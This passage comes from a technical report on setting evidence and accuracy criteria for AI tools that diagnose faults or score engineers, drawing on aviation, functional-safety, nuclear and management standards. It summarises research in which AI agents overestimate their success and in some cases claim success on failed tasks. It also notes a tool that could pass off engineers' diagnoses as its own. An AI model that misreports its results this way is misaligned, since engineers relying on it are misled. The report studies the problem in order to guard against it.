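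The guidance behind these proposals is also a draft. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3. It also covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their uses may be.

Two industry standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are jointly writing a more detailed standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in SAE's numbering). It will set out a process for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists the standard as under development. A vendor who advertises compliance with ED-324 should have to name the draft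 or edition.

### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as a shutdown system that closes a valve when gas escapes. The general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions from safety integrity level 1 to level 4. For a function that operates only rarely, level 1 means failing on fewer than one demand in ten, and level 4 means failing on fewer than one in 10,000.

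IEC 61508 also covers the software tools that engineers use to build safety systems. It classifies them by how an error in the tool could affect the finished software.

| Class | Worst effect of a tool error | Conventional example | AI example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | It cannot affect the safety software | Text editor | Assistant that corrects spelling in design notes | A justified choice of tool |
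| T2 | It can hide a defect but cannot create one | Program that measures test coverage | Model that reviews the results of shutdown tests | Documented behaviour, and an assessment of reliance and possible failures |
| T3 | It can put a defect into the safety software | Compiler | Agent that writes shutdown logic | The T2 evidence, plus evidence that the tool conforms to its specification |

Evidence for a T3 tool can come from a record of successful use in similar work, from tests of the tool, or from both. Engineers must also justify each new version. These requirements are awkward for an agent built on a hosted language model, because the supplier may replace the model and there is no complete specification of the model's behaviour to test against.

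The compressor-station tool fits none of these classes because it advises people while the plant is running. If it could directly influence the safety system, for instance by silencing a gas alarm, it would count as part of that system under IEC 61508 and the full software requirements would apply. If it can only read data and display advice, the tool rules do not cover it. T2 is the nearest analogy, since a report that wrongly blames a drifting detector conceals a leak much as a bad test tool conceals a bug. The operator should at least do the T2 assessment, writing down who relies on the output and how it could mislead them.

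IEC 61511, the version for process plants, allows an operator to credit an ordinary control system with reducing a risk by no more than a factor of ten unless the system meets the standard for safety systems. The compressor station therefore cannot use a diagnostic tool's advertised accuracy to justify removing a shutdown system.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has very little on AI. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers AI more fully. It classifies uses of AI by their relation to the safety function: the AI may carry out part of the function, help engineers develop it, affect it indirectly, or be isolated from it. It also classifies the technology by whether existing standards can assure it, additional methods can fill the gaps, or no adequate set of methods is known. Example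 B's advice would probably count as an indirect effect. A language-model agent inside the shutdown function would probably fall into the class with no known adequate methods.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn that report into requirements, guidance and worked examples. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that Annex C of Part 1 deals with qualifying AI-based tools, but still describes the series as an emerging standard. Until ISO's catalogue lists a part as published, a company can use that part as a checklist but should not demand certified compliance with it.

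Siddique also argues that qualifying the tool under IEC 61508 is not enough, because qualification addresses whether a tool works correctly and predictably but not how its output affects the people who read it. In the paper, the tool is an AI that drafts hazard analyses. An engineer who starts from such a draft may spend her time checking the hazards it lists and never think of the ones it omits. She may also drop a hazard she had identified herself because it is not in the draft.

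In Siddique's model these effects multiply. If three of them each left an engineer with 80% of her ability to find missing hazards, she would keep about half of it overall (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The same tool does less damage if she writes her own analysis first and then asks the AI to look for gaps. Siddique therefore argues that organisations should qualify the whole workflow. The model is theoretical and some of its inputs are estimates, but the precaution takes little effort. In Example B, the engineer on call could note her own first suspicion before opening the tool's report.

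### Nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to study AI. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains in detail why the usual methods of justifying software are hard to apply to AI. It is advice to the regulator and does not bind nuclear operators.

In Britain's nuclear industry, the case for a computer-based safety system has two parts. The first, production excellence, is a demonstration that the developers followed good practice at every stage, from specification to commissioning. The second, independent confidence-building measures, is a separate and thorough assessment of the finished system, which may reveal faults that the developers missed.

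AI makes it harder to rely on good development practice. Such practice depends on a specification of what the system should do for every input, but most AI tasks have no such specification. Adelard observes that if someone could write one, ordinary software could probably do the job. In practice, the training data serve as the specification, so any gaps or mistakes in the data become part of it. Good practice for AI development also changes so fast that a written version may soon be out of date.

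Independent assessment is harder when assessors have to treat the trained model as a black box and can only test it, as is often the case. If simpler software gives correct results on two similar inputs, assessors have some reason to expect correct results for inputs between them. That inference is unsafe for AI models because they can behave erratically between test cases. Testing every input is also impossible. If the payment platform has 30 services, each of which can be healthy, slow or down, there are about 206 trillion combinations, even before considering the contents of the logs. Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to provide the confidence a nuclear safety system needs.

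Repairs raise a similar problem, because retraining a model to fix one wrong diagnosis may change any of its other answers. The developer therefore has to repeat all the tests, whereas engineers who correct one line of conventional software can retest only what depends on it.

Adelard proposes shifting attention from the model to the system around it. Designers should assume that the AI will sometimes be wrong and design the plant to tolerate its errors. They can also tune a model so that its errors are more likely to be the safer kind. For example, an access-control camera can refuse entry when the identification is uncertain. The compressor-station tool could report a possible leak whenever the evidence does not clearly favour a drifting detector. This would cause more false alarms, and if there are too many, operators may start to ignore them.

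A human supervisor counts as protection only if they can recognise a bad output and have time to act on it. Otherwise, according to the report, they may serve mainly as a "liability sink", someone blamed for errors they had no realistic way to catch. Many of the uses now proposed for nuclear plants are in design and maintenance, where staff have more opportunity to check an output before using it.

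A company can use the study's two-leg structure. For Example B, that would mean asking the vendor how it built the tool and then having someone independent of the vendor assess it. The company cannot use the study to decide that a tool is good enough, because the study provides no acceptance test and recommends more research even on what should count as an AI failure.

### Management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, consider effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as data, testing, event logs and suppliers. The organisation decides which it needs and justifies leaving out the rest. A certification body then audits the management system and issues a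 certificate for a stated scope.

The certificate covers the management system, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy for products. Suppose a vendor wants its diagnostic tool to find the right cause in 60% of incidents, measures 62%, records the result and reviews it every quarter. The vendor could satisfy an auditor even though the tool is wrong in more than a third of incidents. The certificate's scope may also exclude the team that built the product, and the vendor may change the underlying model between audits.

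A certificate is still useful to a buyer because a certified vendor is more likely to be able to find last year's test records and to have someone responsible for handling complaints. The buyer should ask for the certificate's scope, the list of controls the vendor chose and the test results for the exact version on offer. Of these, only the test results bear directly on diagnosis.

The certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act either. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard for it, EN 18286.

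### Team management

Established engineering standards cover team management, but not how to validate an AI tool that evaluates engineers. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, on software life-cycle processes, includes planning projects, tracking progress and making sure staff have the necessary skills. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939 covers measurement in engineering projects. IEEE 7005 covers how employers collect, use and share data about employees. None of them sets an acceptable error rate for performance scores.

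The measurement standard is still useful for Example A because it starts with the decision. A manager first states what she needs to know, then chooses a measure to help her find out, and later checks whether it did. For example, the number of tickets each engineer closed last year is weak evidence of who can safely change the authorisation service. A manager who applied the method honestly would discard many dashboard figures before anyone trained a model on them.

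ISO 10667, a standard from outside engineering, deals directly with assessing people at work. It places duties on both the organisation ordering an assessment and the provider carrying it out, and it calls for evidence that the method is reliable, valid and fair for its purpose. The standard was written for tests, interviews and similar procedures, so a company would have to adapt it to a tool that reads a year of code reviews.

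Waller's slides list the assessment of training performance among aviation's uses of AI, which is a partial parallel to Example A. Flight training has the advantage that many pilots can fly the same simulator exercise and several instructors can mark the same recording. Example A lacks this advantage because no two engineers do the same year's work. The ethics objectives in the slides apply more easily to Example A, since they cover privacy, unfair bias and the loss of skills among people who use the tool.

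The concept of an operational domain also applies here. The company could state that Example A's scores apply only to engineers with at least nine months of ordinary work in the year. For anyone who took long leave, changed teams or spent the year training others, the tool would give no score and a manager would assess the work directly. A score from such a year would no longer put someone on a redundancy list. The company would also have to make sure managers did not treat a missing score as a bad one.

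### Choosing for each function

It is best to choose standards separately for each function, because one product can contain both a harmless feature and a dangerous one. The company should first identify any standard that a law, regulator or contract already requires. At the compressor station, this may decide much of the choice, since process plants commonly use IEC 61511. Then the company should write down what would happen if the function gave a wrong answer and nobody noticed, and who or what would catch the error. If it is relying only on engineers to spot the error, it needs evidence that they do.

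Following a whole aviation standard would be excessive for the payment tool, and a small team might never finish the paperwork. The team could instead take the written operating conditions from aviation, the reliance assessment from IEC 61508 and the independent assessment from nuclear practice. It should say that it borrowed these practices, in terms a customer can check, such as "We define operating conditions as EASA proposes". Calling the tool "EASA-compliant" would be false because EASA has never assessed it.

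| Function | Closest standard | What to use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example B: payment faults | European aviation framework, by analogy | Written operating conditions, and evidence in proportion to reliance | No pass mark for diagnosis, and a severity scale designed for flight safety |
| Example B: bearing wear | IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Trip systems that work even if the prediction is wrong | The tool classes do not cover live advice |
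| Example B: gas leak or drifting detector | IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Full safety requirements if the tool can silence an alarm, and a default to "leak" when unsure | No settled way to show that a language-model agent meets a safety integrity level |
| Example A: scores and appraisals | ISO 10667 | Evidence of reliability, validity and fairness | No agreed measure of a correct score |
| Example A: task assignment | ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 | An explicit record of the skills each project needs | No test of whether another engineer would have done better |
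| Example A: delivery forecasts | ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939 | A defined measure, checked against actual delivery dates | No required accuracy |
| Both: the vendor's organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | Audited responsibilities, records and procedures | No evidence that a particular output is right |

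## Setting the accuracy and evidence required before reliance

None of these standards sets a pass mark for tools that diagnose faults or score people, so the company has to set its own. It should do so before it sees any test results, because a team that has already bought a tool will be tempted to accept whatever score the tool gets.

A written criterion has to settle five points. For the payment tool in Example B, they might be:

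- the decision: whether the engineer on call may undo a release because the tool blames it;
- the operating conditions: incidents on 30 named services, at any hour, with logs and metrics available;
- the errors that matter: naming a wrong cause, as opposed to misdating a harmless log entry;
- current practice: how long engineers take without the tool, and how often their first diagnosis is right;
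- abstention: when the tool must decline to name a cause.

If the tool mostly solves incidents that an engineer would have solved in two minutes, it will look accurate but save almost no time compared with current practice. Its wrong answers will fall mainly in the hard incidents, where a false lead wastes the most time. The company should therefore estimate the time saved using the incidents the tool gets right and the time lost using those it gets wrong, because the average length of all incidents would hide the difference between the two groups.

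### Break-even accuracy

Suppose a right diagnosis saves *s* minutes compared with current practice, and a wrong one adds *w* minutes if the engineer acts on it without checking. If the tool is right with probability *p*, acting on its diagnoses without checking saves an average of *ps* − (1 − *p*)*w* minutes per use. That average is positive only if *p* is greater than *w*/(*s* + *w*).

With illustrative values of *s* = 30 minutes and *w* = 45 minutes, the break-even accuracy is 45/75, or 60%. A tool that is right 45% of the time would lose 11.25 minutes per use on average (0.45 × 30 − 0.55 × 45). If a wrong lead wasted five hours (*w* = 300), as it easily could in an outage like the European Central Bank's, the break-even accuracy would rise to 300/330, or 91%.

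A quick check can turn the loss into a gain. Suppose the engineer spends five minutes comparing servers with and without the suspect release, and this catches 80% of wrong answers. She then acts on a wrong answer in only 11% of uses (0.55 × 0.2), and the average becomes a gain of 3.55 minutes (13.5 − 4.95 − 5). The break-even accuracy falls from 60% to about 36%.

These figures assume that the check never rejects a right answer and that a wrong answer causes no further loss once she has caught it. At 45% accuracy, the gain disappears if the check catches fewer than about two-thirds of wrong answers or rejects more than about a quarter of right ones. The company should therefore test the check as well as the tool.

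By the same calculation, the check is no longer worthwhile once the tool is more than about 86% accurate, because the five minutes it takes per use then outweigh the errors it prevents. Dropping the check at that point may be reasonable for late payments but would be reckless for gas alarms.

### Errors that an average hides

The break-even calculation treats every wrong answer as a delay. Suppose the compressor station has 1,000 gas alarms, of which 20 are real leaks and the rest are caused by drifting detectors. A tool that explains 990 of them correctly is 99% accurate, but all ten errors could be real leaks that it attributed to detector drift. With the same values for *s* and *w*, the tool would save more than 29 minutes per alarm while giving the all-clear for half of the real leaks.

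Putting a price on injury only partly solves the problem. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001. But it treated cost-benefit analysis as one factor among several and allowed the severity of a harm to count for more than its likelihood. An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. The company benefits from the time saved, while the technician may be injured or the engineer may lose her job.

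HSE sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The consultancy Risktec explains that a risk in the middle band is tolerable only if reducing it further is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. For AI advice, this leads to three possible controls.

The first is a separate limit for each severe error. The station might require that the tool mistake no more than one real leak in 100 for a detector fault, whatever its overall accuracy. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI advice in process plants. It checks, among other things, whether valid evidence supports the advice, whether procedure permits the proposed action and what the action would physically do. Advice that fails any of these checks gets no overall score, so a good explanation cannot make up for a dangerous action.

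Misra and colleagues also judge the diagnosis and the action separately. A tool might correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and then recommend a step that breaks procedure. In Example B, it might correctly blame a release, but engineers can no longer undo that release safely because it also changed the database. So far the scheme covers two kinds of plant, both modelled by the same team, and includes no results for actual tools.

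The second control is an independent safeguard. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can assure by conventional methods. Suppose the tool misses one leak in 20, and a mandatory reading from a portable detector misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, only one leak in 2,000 goes undetected. But if technicians skip the reading one time in ten because the tool's report reassured them, about one leak in 180 goes undetected. The station would need a lock or permit that makes the reading unavoidable.

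The third is not to rely on the tool. HSE considers banning an activity when its benefits cannot justify its risks. Using Example A's scores to choose people for redundancy is a strong candidate for this. The harm is severe and hard to reverse, and without an agreed correct score the company cannot show that it has met any error limit. If a manager guarded against errors by first assessing everyone independently, the score would add little.

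Managers also make mistakes, and nobody measures those either, but this doesn't show that the tool is better. A tool can repeat one mistake across all 120 engineers, whereas a team lead's mistakes mostly stay within her team.

### How many tests are enough

A limit on severe errors is only useful if the company can test whether the tool meets it. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing all 300 therefore supports an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly this upper limit, so supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. If one test fails, the company would need about 475 tests in total to support the 1% limit.

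Only tests with real or realistically simulated leaks count as evidence for the leak limit. If the system catches all four leaks that occur in a year of use, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53%. HSE warns against treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it accepts that a persistent lack of evidence may be informative if people have searched thoroughly.

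Testing alone would also take far too long to establish very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after *n* hours without failure, and with no other information, the odds of another *n* failure-free hours are only about even. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours this way would take around 115,000 years of testing. Strong prior evidence from conventional engineering can reduce the testing needed by a factor of about ten, but this may not apply to an opaque AI model. This is a further reason to rely on the guard for safety.

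The tests must also be independent. Replaying ten incidents 30 times each does not give 300 independent tests, and neither do 300 alerts from one bad release. All the tests must use the same version of the tool, so the count starts again whenever the model changes.

Ordinary accuracy is also less certain than it looks when there are few tests. Each range below is a 95% Wilson score interval, which shows the true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result.

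| Test result | Accuracy in the test | Compatible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 right out of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 right out of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 240 right out of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| 20 right out of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

The interval for 16 right out of 20 extends below the 60% break-even, even though the score itself is 80%, so the company should compare the lower end of the interval with its criterion. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula for error bars, which relies on the central limit theorem, works badly with small tests. For 20 right out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true accuracy is certain to be 100%. Even in simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian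 intervals, which are available in standard statistical software.

### Separate criteria for each class of fault

A tool's overall accuracy depends on the mix of faults in the test. Suppose the payment tool is tested on 90 faults caused by releases and 10 caused by the database. It gets 88 of the release faults and two of the database faults right, so its accuracy is 90%. The company then improves its release process until half of all faults come from the database. With no change to the tool, its accuracy falls to about 59%, just below break-even.

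The accuracy of actual tools also varies by class of fault. At Meta, Ghosh and colleagues found that their agent named the exact cause of 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network faults but only 25% of faults from experiments and their rollout. The time a tool saves or loses will also differ by class, so each class may have its own break-even point.

The engineer on call does not know the true class of fault when she reads the report, so she needs to know how often the tool is right when it attributes a fault to a release. Suppose it had attributed all eight database faults it missed to releases. In the original test, 88 of the 96 such reports would then have been right, or 92%. After the change in the mix, that figure would drop to about 55%. The company should therefore set limits for each true class and for each kind of answer, and recalculate them when the mix changes.

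Bowyer and colleagues also advise analysing sub-tasks separately, which requires more test incidents. Testing eight classes with 100 incidents each takes 800 incidents, and few companies have that many with reliably identified causes. Engineers can create some of the missing cases by fault injection. Where a class still has too little evidence, the tool should display a warning and present its answer only as a lead for the engineer to investigate.

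### Calibration and the abstention threshold

A confidence figure is meant to help the engineer judge which of a tool's reports deserve more trust. The figure is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so a well-calibrated model that gives 80% confidence is right 80% of the time (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). To measure calibration, testers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

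A perfectly calibrated tool can still give no help in choosing between reports. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy. If the payment tool is right 45% of the time and puts "45%" on every report, the figure is correct, but the engineer cannot use it to tell which reports to follow. The confidence figures must also discriminate, meaning that right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones.

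If it does, the tool can abstain below a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on weighing the consequences of errors against those of declining to answer. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers given but also lowers coverage, the share of cases that get an answer.

The break-even calculation gives the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule in which a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and abstaining scores zero. Answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds τ. The break-even calculation is equivalent, with τ equal to *w*/(*s* + *w*), so the payment tool's threshold is 60% if engineers act without checking and about 36% if they make the five-minute check.

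Suppose that across 100 incidents the tool gets 24 of 30 high-confidence answers right, 15 of 30 medium-confidence answers, and six of 40 low-confidence answers. The illustrative gains below are averages over all 100 incidents and assume that abstaining causes no loss.

| Answers shown | Coverage | Right among those shown | Gain if unchecked | Gain with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 45% | −11.25 minutes | 3.55 minutes |
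| High and medium confidence | 60% | 65% | 2.25 minutes | 6.81 minutes |
| High confidence only | 30% | 80% | 4.50 minutes | 5.16 minutes |

The medium-confidence answers are worth showing only with the check. They are right just half the time, so showing them without the check reduces the gain, even though it leaves overall accuracy at 65%, above break-even.

If the engineer does nothing but wait 15 minutes for a report that names no cause, she loses that time, so she should keep investigating in the meantime. The report can still help her. Ghosh and colleagues have their agent return a partial assessment when it abstains, which may rule out one explanation or suggest the next test. At the compressor station, an abstention must not clear the alarm, and staff must keep treating it as a leak.

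A very strict threshold is also difficult to verify because few answers meet it. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting an error rate based on fewer than 50 accepted answers. A vendor that reports no errors above 95% confidence should also report how many answers reached that level.

### How well language models judge their own answers

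Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that a language model's stated confidence often carries some information, but a company should not use the raw figure as a probability. In a preregistered study of 11 models, Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions. When predicting a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence but had less than a 10% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, stating about 80% when their chance of being right was 92%. If diagnostic tools behave in the same way, they will be most overconfident in the hardest incidents, when engineers most need to know that a diagnosis may be wrong.

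Some models' stated confidence is much more reliable than others'. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. The best two scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The worst, at 0.367, was one of Google's more recent models, so a company cannot assume that a supplier's update will preserve calibration.

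Results for agents are more relevant to Example B and less encouraging. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 software repair tasks to agents built on three models, then asked the same models to review the repairs and estimate the chance of success.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
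| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely separated successful repairs from failed ones. Given one of each, the models would have rated the successful one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, where 50% is chance. A standard statistical correction cut the GPT model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but could not improve its ranking of the repairs. After such a correction, an engineer learns little more from the confidence figure than the agent's overall success rate. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. It also seemed to improve the ranking for two of the models, though the sample was too small to be sure.

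When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models for predictions before any repair, all three agreed on the outcome of 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A vendor that presents agreement among several models as confirmation should have to show how often the models are right when they agree.

All the models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) overestimated their success on 1,140 short programming tasks, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that explicitly signal when they have finished a task. On one set of tasks, the agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

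One response is to calculate confidence from the record of the investigation. *ARGUS* (2026), a tool that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes (software for running applications across many servers), dropped the model's own confidence figure because it was uncalibrated and changed between runs of the same scenario. It instead assigns a label based on how many of its queries succeeded and how many other sources, such as past incidents, contributed. The label is consistent and easy to inspect, but it measures only how much evidence the tool collected, so a tool that successfully queries the wrong service could still get the top label.

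Another response is to train a separate model to decide which answers to show. On one set of trivia questions, Terven and colleagues' selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, it scored worse than a system that always abstained. At a threshold of 65%, which should have kept errors below 35%, automatic marking counted 45.7% of its answers as wrong. The marking was sometimes too strict, but correcting a sample by hand did not show that answering was better than abstaining.

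For each class of fault, the company should calibrate any confidence figure on its own incidents and test it on later ones. It should repeat this whenever the model changes. Until it has that evidence, it should not use the figure to decide which reports engineers may act on.

### A criterion in writing

One criterion for the payment tool might cover payment failures that occur within two hours of a release on one of the 30 named services. The engineer on call may undo the release that the tool identifies as the cause, but only after comparing servers with and without that release. The lower end of the 95% interval for the tool's accuracy in such reports must be above 36%, and the comparison must catch at least 80% of the tool's wrong answers. The tool must abstain if logs or metrics are missing, or if its calibrated confidence is below 36%.

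A tool that is right 45% of the time would need about 120 independent incidents to pass the accuracy test. If the company has only 20 and cannot create more by fault injection, engineers can still read the tool's reports but must confirm the cause themselves before undoing anything.

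## Testing a tool that diagnoses technical systems

Few companies have 120 past release faults whose causes they are sure of, so the evidence for the payment tool in Example B has to come from several kinds of test. Engineers first cause faults deliberately in a test copy of the platform. They then replay past incidents, run the tool on live incidents without showing anyone its reports, and finally let the engineer on call see the reports under supervision. With each step, the tests become more realistic and the tool's mistakes become more harmful.

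| Stage | What the company does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Breaks a test copy in a known way | Whether the tool finds a cause that is certain | Real traffic, and faults nobody thought of |
| Replay | Runs the tool on saved data from a past incident | How it does on the company's own faults | Whether it would have got the data in time |
| Shadow mode | Runs it on live incidents and hides the output | Speed, missing data and load on other systems | Whether engineers work better with it |
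| Supervised use | Shows engineers the reports, which they must confirm before acting | Effect on repair time | Rare but severe errors |

### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection gives the most certain answer key, provided the fault takes effect. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 754 cases built from 57 types of fault in two demonstration applications, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. Both ran on Kubernetes, which moves and restarts programs automatically and can therefore undo an injected fault. For instance, if engineers bar new programs from one server, Kubernetes may start them on another.

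For each case, the team's software restored a clean system, confirmed that it was healthy, injected the fault and checked that the expected failure had appeared. The team dropped 46 of its 800 planned faults because they never produced a stable, diagnosable failure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) discarded far more, keeping only 1,430 of 9,152 injections, or 16%. At that rate, a company that wants 120 usable cases should plan for about 770 injections.

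Public test cases need the same scrutiny. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) screened 542 cases from eight public datasets and rejected 194. The most common reasons were that the system was already unhealthy before the fault (69 cases) and that the data held no sign of the fault (56). They also deleted the log lines and programs left behind by fault-injection software, since a tool could otherwise use these traces to locate the fault.

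Testing a tool only on easy faults can hide a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues found that, on the train-ticket system, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of easy faults and 89% of medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The hard faults were slowdowns in which every service could look healthy. The best of the 11 models diagnosed 29% of them. A payment company that injected only crashes and wrong settings would not discover that its tool missed such slowdowns.

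The same injection can also cause a mild failure in one run and a severe one in the next, so comparing two products on separate live runs is unfair. Wang and colleagues therefore saved the responses of 12 diagnostic tools during each verified failure and let every model choose which saved responses to query. A query outside the saved set returned an error or an empty result, so a company that copies the method should check that no product under test treats either as evidence that the system is healthy.

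### Replaying incidents without giving away the answer

Replaying past incidents tests the tool on the company's own faults, but knowledge from after the incident can leak into the test. Suppose payments fail at 14:02, and at 15:30 an engineer renames the ticket "Payment failures after 13:55 configuration change". If the tool reads the ticket's current title during a replay, it gets the answer before running any queries.

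| Where later knowledge gets in | How to keep it out |
|---|---|
| Incident reviews, renamed tickets and chat | Supply only the alert and the text that existed when it fired |
| Monitoring data fetched today | Use responses saved during the incident |
| The tool's library of past incidents | Load a copy from before the incident |
| Instructions or examples tuned on the same incidents | Test on later incidents that nobody used for tuning |
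| The language model's training data | Prefer unpublished incidents, or ones from after its training ended |

Removing the answer from written reports takes careful reading. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from services run by Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Atlassian. Two annotators read each report, and the team deleted sentences in the summaries that revealed the cause or the repair. Alerts can also reveal too much. Bi and colleagues tested a published agent that had originally received alerts naming the type of fault, so they withheld that field.

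The cases used to tune a tool should be older than the cases used to test it. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) lets its tool learn from the first 80% of cases in time order and tests it on the last 20%. A random split could put one failure from a bad release in the tuning set and another from the same release in the test set, and the tool would only have to recognise the second one.

A control run helps to detect leakage. The team gives the tool the alert but no logs, metrics or traces, and counts how often it still names the cause. A high score means something has leaked or the answers are easy to guess. If 60 of the company's last 100 incidents began in the authorisation service, a program that always names that service scores 60%. Bi and colleagues cite audits in which simple rules, or guesses made without monitoring data, scored highly on some public benchmarks. The payment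 tool should have to beat the best such guess by a clear margin.

Replay has limits that no precaution removes. Ghosh and colleagues, who built Meta's diagnostic agent Diviner, note that replay can't recover data that nobody saved or reproduce live permissions, rate limits and delays. They also leave out incidents that lack a reliable reference answer. Excluding them is sensible, but the incidents nobody could explain are probably among the hardest, so a replay score is likely to overstate how well the tool performs. The company should publish the number of incidents it excluded next to the score.

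### Shadow mode and supervised use

A correct diagnosis is of little use if the engineer has already reached it. Diviner took a median of 7 minutes to produce a first useful hypothesis and about 15 to reach a final conclusion. In 5% of investigations, the conclusion took longer than 24 minutes. If the engineer on call in Example B usually spots a bad release within ten minutes, a tool with those timings would often reach its conclusion after the engineer did. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced responder may be faster on familiar failures. They partly solved the problem by starting Diviner on earlier, weaker alerts, which made its output available a median of roughly half an hour sooner in matched incidents.

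Shadow mode compares how quickly the tool and the engineers diagnose real incidents. The company stores each of the tool's reports with the time it arrived and keeps it locked until reviewers have settled the cause. The company must also keep the tool out of the incident chat, where it could read "looks like the 13:55 config" and return the engineers' diagnosis as its own. The trial also needs a cap on queries, because the tool can send them much faster than a person and overload the monitoring systems that the responders need.

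Once engineers can see the tool's reports, an engineer who followed its advice may write its diagnosis into the incident review, which is then treated as proof that the tool was right. During supervised use, a reviewer should establish the cause of at least a sample of incidents from the raw data, without reading the tool's report.

### Right answers without the evidence

The payment tool can be right for a bad reason, like the model that had in effect learned to recognise summer. If it names the 13:55 configuration as the cause only because configuration changes cause most of the company's incidents, the answer still counts as a success in the test. A grounded diagnosis avoids this because every step rests on evidence the engineer can look up.

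Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for grounding on OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 cases. Their results include three figures that a vendor could truthfully advertise. The models named exactly the right set of root causes in 20.7% of cases and at least one correct service in 76.0%, so more than half of all answers included a correct service but also missed a cause or added a false one. Only 61.5% of answers followed a verified path from the fault to the symptom.

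Wang and colleagues, whose results date from November 2026, listed the facts an investigator would need to confirm each cause and accepted alternative ways of establishing them. GPT-5 identified the right component and fault type in 68% of cases on both applications. In 33.1% of the online-shop cases and 29.4% of the train-ticket cases, it gave the right answer without collecting all of those facts, so between 43% and 49% of its right answers were not fully supported.

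In one such run, with a model that Wang and colleagues do not name, an agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong database port. The agent had confirmed that port 34001 refused connections, which would also have happened if the database had stopped. It never looked up the database's actual port, 3306.

The answer key might have been too strict, so the team audited 100 correct but incomplete runs from three models. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it guessed from evidence that fitted several causes. In the other five, it established the cause in a valid way that the key did not include.

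A diagnosis that is right by luck may not restore payments as quickly as a sound one, because the engineer on call doesn't know the right answer when she reads the report. If the evidence is incomplete, she can't tell whether the diagnosis is a lucky guess or a wrong one, and she may also lack the detail she needs for the repair, such as the correct port.

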